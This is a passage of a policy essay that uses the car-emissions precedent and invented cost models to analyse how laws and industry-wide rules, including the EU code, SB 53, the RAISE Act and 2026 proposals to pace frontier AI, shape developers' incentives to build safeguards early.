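Economists call this kind of rule technology-forcing because firms can meet its standard only by developing something new. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) uses the 1970 car limits to discuss what such a rule needs to work. A basic problem is that punishing firms that miss the standard may hurt the government itself.

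Suppose, using invented figures, that each car maker has to spend $1 billion to meet an exhaust limit and would lose $10 billion if the government stopped it from selling cars. Investing pays if the chance of enforcement is above 10%. But if no company is ready at the deadline, enforcing the law would shut down the whole industry and cost the country $50 billion. Another year of dirty exhaust would cost only $5 billion, so the government grants an extension. The companies can work this out years ahead, so none of them spends the $1 billion.

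Now suppose that most of the companies are ready. The government can stop the remaining few without causing a shortage of cars. Enforcement costs the country only $3 billion, less than the harm from another year of pollution, so the threat is believable, and the companies that invested are glad they did. Both outcomes are possible under the same law. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so companies have a reason to tell everyone, including one another, that the limit is impossible to meet.

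A company takes a risk if it prepares to meet the limit when its rivals don't. It makes enforcement against them somewhat more likely, and it could win their customers. But if the government grants an extension anyway, the company has spent $1 billion that its rivals saved. It has also shown that the limit is achievable, which may encourage the regulator to set a tighter one next time.

A smaller penalty can be more credible. A fine of $200 a car would cost a company that sells three million cars a year $600 million annually, without forcing any factory to close. The company would recover its $1 billion investment within 20 months by avoiding the fine. The government could still back down, and Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax may not solve the hold-up problem, which is a reason not to rely on fines alone.

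#### AI developers and car makers

The chance of enforcement in this example is much like p, the probability discussed earlier that a rule will apply and the developer will obey it. The car case also shows that p can depend on what rivals do. If no leading developer has state-grade security when models need it, a government that insisted on it would have to stop all of them. But if one developer had built it, nobody could call it impossible, and the government could let that developer continue while holding back the others. Alder's early start would then put pressure on Birch even if Birch had never taken its own policy seriously.

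California's experience is also a reason to distrust an industry's own estimates of lead time. Car makers had an interest in exaggerating how long the work would take, and so does an AI developer that wants a weaker rule. The sources that put state-grade security years away include people outside the companies, which makes the claim more credible, but a developer's word alone shouldn't settle it. Independent suppliers could check such estimates if they believe developers will have to buy what they invent.

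In one respect, a government could threaten AI developers more credibly than car makers. Every new car had to meet the limits, so strict enforcement would have stopped production and put people out of work. A developer that has to hold back a new model can keep selling its old ones, so the immediate damage is smaller, at least while the hold is short. A government that fears a foreign rival may still be unwilling to impose one.

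AI developers have a much less favourable timetable than car makers had. Congress set the car makers' deadline about four years in advance, whereas a capability threshold has no fixed date, and a model may reach it with only 12 months' warning. An extension is also riskier for AI. An extra year of exhaust did roughly as much harm as the year before, and later cars could still be made to meet the limits. With AI capabilities doubling every four months, a one-year extension would let developers go three doublings past the threshold without the safeguard, and a government can't recall a stolen model as it can a car.

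There were about as few car makers as there are frontier developers today, but they and the importers all faced the same limits in the American market. A developer that follows its own framework has no such protection from less careful rivals.

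## How laws and industry-wide rules change the incentive

A law could give AI developers that protection by making all of them wait for the same safeguard. It would also change their incentive to start building the safeguard early, and would sometimes weaken that incentive.

In the earlier cost model, one developer starts work on its safeguard 30 months ahead. The safeguard is equally likely to take any time from 12 to 36 months. Starting a month earlier costs $50 million, each month of hold costs $2 billion, and p, the chance that the rule applies and the company obeys it, is 10%. Enforcement raises p. A rule that also binds competitors lowers the cost of a hold, because customers have no better model to switch to. The figures below are invented.

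| Rule | p | Cost of a month on hold | Best head start | Average hold, if the developer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 10% | $2 billion | 30 months | 0.75 months |
| Enforced on this company alone | 90% | $2 billion | 35.3 months | About 7 hours |
| Covers every company, weakly enforced | 10% | $400 million | None | 24 months |
| Covers every company, enforced | 90% | $400 million | 32.7 months | About a week |
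| The same, but waiting is very cheap | 90% | $100 million | 22.7 months | 3.7 months |

Enforcement matters most for companies that don't take the rule seriously. Increasing p from 2% to 10% raises the best head start from zero to 30 months, while increasing it from 10% to 90% adds only about five more months.

By itself, a rule that covers every company removes the reason to build safeguards early, since a company that loses little by waiting won't spend much to avoid it. But p probably wouldn't stay at 10%, because a company whose rivals are also waiting loses its best excuse for breaking the rule. If p rises to 50% as the cost of a hold falls to $400 million, the two changes cancel out and the best head start is 30 months again. The rule would then be far more credible, but companies would not build safeguards any sooner.

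The incentive to build safeguards quickly depends on when companies may resume development. If each company may resume as soon as its own safeguard works, Alder can finish ten months before Birch and spend those months pulling ahead, so both have reason to hurry. If nobody may resume until everybody is ready, Alder gains nothing by finishing early, and Birch can hold Alder back by being slow. Letting companies resume separately seems better for getting safeguards built, but it also rewards any company that can get a weak one approved, so someone other than the company has to do the approving.

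Public construction lowers the cost to a developer of starting early. With a $20 billion secure data centre and a hold costing $2 billion a month, a developer had reason to build early only if p was above about 29%. If the government pays half the construction cost, that threshold drops to 17%, and if it pays 90%, to 4%. Facilities like those Nevo proposes would also shorten the hold for a developer that had never believed in its own rule, because the slow work would already be done. However, companies may stop building their own facilities once the government promises to provide them, and the government may then finish late.

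### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. A company can show that it meets them by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with warning time.

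A company that signs must divide each of the most serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

The company must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards it would need at each tier. It doesn't have to estimate how long those safeguards would take to build, or start building them by any particular date, so it could forecast a trigger in 12 months and list safeguards that take three years. If the code also required lead times, the regulator could calculate the length of the coming hold by subtracting the time until the trigger from the lead time.

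According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the rule is that a company decides whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it has to add safeguards, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also explains, and assess the risks again. The company also has to act when it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

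Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable but must justify it to the EU's regulators. On security, the chapter names insiders and outside thieves who don't work for a state, and the company decides which other attackers to expect. A developer could therefore follow the code without planning for SL5.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $81 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's run rate in October, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, about what a five-week hold would cost at $2 billion a month. No company would accept a two-year hold just to avoid a fine of that size. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market is a bigger threat. It applies even to companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta, because the act still binds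 them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and secures unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify which safeguards a model needs, and it requires a developer to pause only if the developer's own framework does. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

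New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped this ban and follows California's approach.

Fines in both states are small compared with the cost of a hold. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and a hold at $2 billion a month costs that much in about 22 minutes. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court case would also embarrass the company and might worry its investors, so the real penalty is larger than the fine, but these laws can't do much to raise p for a hold of a year or more.

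Laws that enforce safety promises give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has 12 months of warning and promises to wait for the safeguard in the table. Keeping that promise would mean an average hold of 12 months, at a cost of $24 billion. If there is only a 10% chance that the company will keep it, the expected cost is $2.4 billion. A law that guaranteed compliance would raise the expected cost to the full $24 billion, which the company could avoid by not making the promise. The fines are weak, which softens this effect, but a company's lawyers will still prefer "we will consider appropriate measures" to a firm commitment.

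Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thezvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". Anthropic may instead be separating its legal duties from ambitions it may not achieve, as companies often do. Either way, the law does not make the more ambitious document binding.

A law can avoid this problem by setting a minimum standard itself. But legislators would have to know what to require, and OpenAI couldn't specify its own safeguards for Critical models until it had such a model.

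### Proposals to make the whole industry wait

In 2026 the companies themselves began asking for common rules. That September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China.

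He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law, even if their reasons are good.

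In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI similarly proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. It argues that without shared standards, the more cautious company loses out, and says its own September pause had "a real competitive cost".

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity tends to improve fairly smoothly as models grow, so a company could see a threshold coming. But to compare scores, companies would need to test on the same text in the same way. A good score also doesn't show whether a model can break into a power station, and OpenAI wants other tests alongside it. At the first threshold, OpenAI would ask mainly whether people can still monitor the model. Making sure they can may depend on research,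 in which case nobody can promise a date for the safeguard.

Anthropic gave Congress more detail about what it would accept. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but it only requires companies to include such a risk in their planning.

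At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could stop training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
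- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A much more capable model couldn't help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without safeguards to match.

The last of these would turn the if-then rule into law. A developer could no longer end its wait by amending its policy, and its rivals would face the same wait. If the developer believed the authorities would enforce the rule, it would have good reason to start early on safeguards that take a long time to develop.

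Preparation can't shorten the 60 to 90 day wait, just as it can't shorten Anthropic's own 14-day wait. At one doubling every four months, the wait amounts to half to three quarters of a doubling. Short holds would also add no delay to research, since a company that can't use its new model for research until day 90 loses no research time by finishing the monitoring on day 89. The rule therefore slightly weakens the incentive to finish quick safeguards in advance, and barely changes the incentive to start early on one that takes two years.

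### The case against slowing down, and the replies

President Trump's main objection is that China would catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei answers that the United States can keep its lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, so he can't count on much goodwill from China when he gets to the international step.

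Amodei's reply works for short holds. He says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is enough for a hold like Astra's. But a developer with a year's warning might have to wait 10 to 33 months for SL5, and most of that range is longer than the lead. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but building the slow parts in advance is a more direct solution. A country that needs only six months to activate its security may not have to give up any of its lead.

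Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes the same short lead but reaches the opposite conclusion. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, so a slowdown by the US alone would end too soon. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their case depends on how long the missing safeguard takes to develop. Amodei's plan might be enough if researchers can learn to align very powerful AI in a year or two, but Lifland doesn't expect them to. Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

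Others distrust whoever would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that large companies would write the rules and that nothing would restrain the regulators. Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups, and the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure to block a model. Neither point helps a newcomer that reaches the frontier later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This worry is fair, because if every company stops for a year, the leader keeps its lead.

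Amodei agrees that voluntary promises aren't enough. He welcomed the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, but argues that the public is in danger if even one company breaks its commitments. Thezvi agrees with much of the plan but doubts it can be enforced. He doesn't see how to define a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and says the evaluators now inside the companies don't have the full access they were promised.

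*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) also makes a case for pacing to people who want AI to advance quickly: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, but had to stop frontier training again after an incident on September 20, for 11 days of repairs that it might have made during the summer hold.

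None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), federal legislation had largely stalled, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders wanted a bill. The White House might well resist.

Even an unlikely law can affect what developers build now. In the original example, a company that puts p at 2% does nothing early. Suppose it also sees a 10% chance of a law that would certainly bind it and its rivals, and a month of hold under that law would cost it $400 million. A month of early work that is sure to shorten the hold is then worth $76 million on average, up from $40 million, which is more than the $50 million it costs. The company should therefore start about 20 months before the trigger, while Congress is still debating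 the law.
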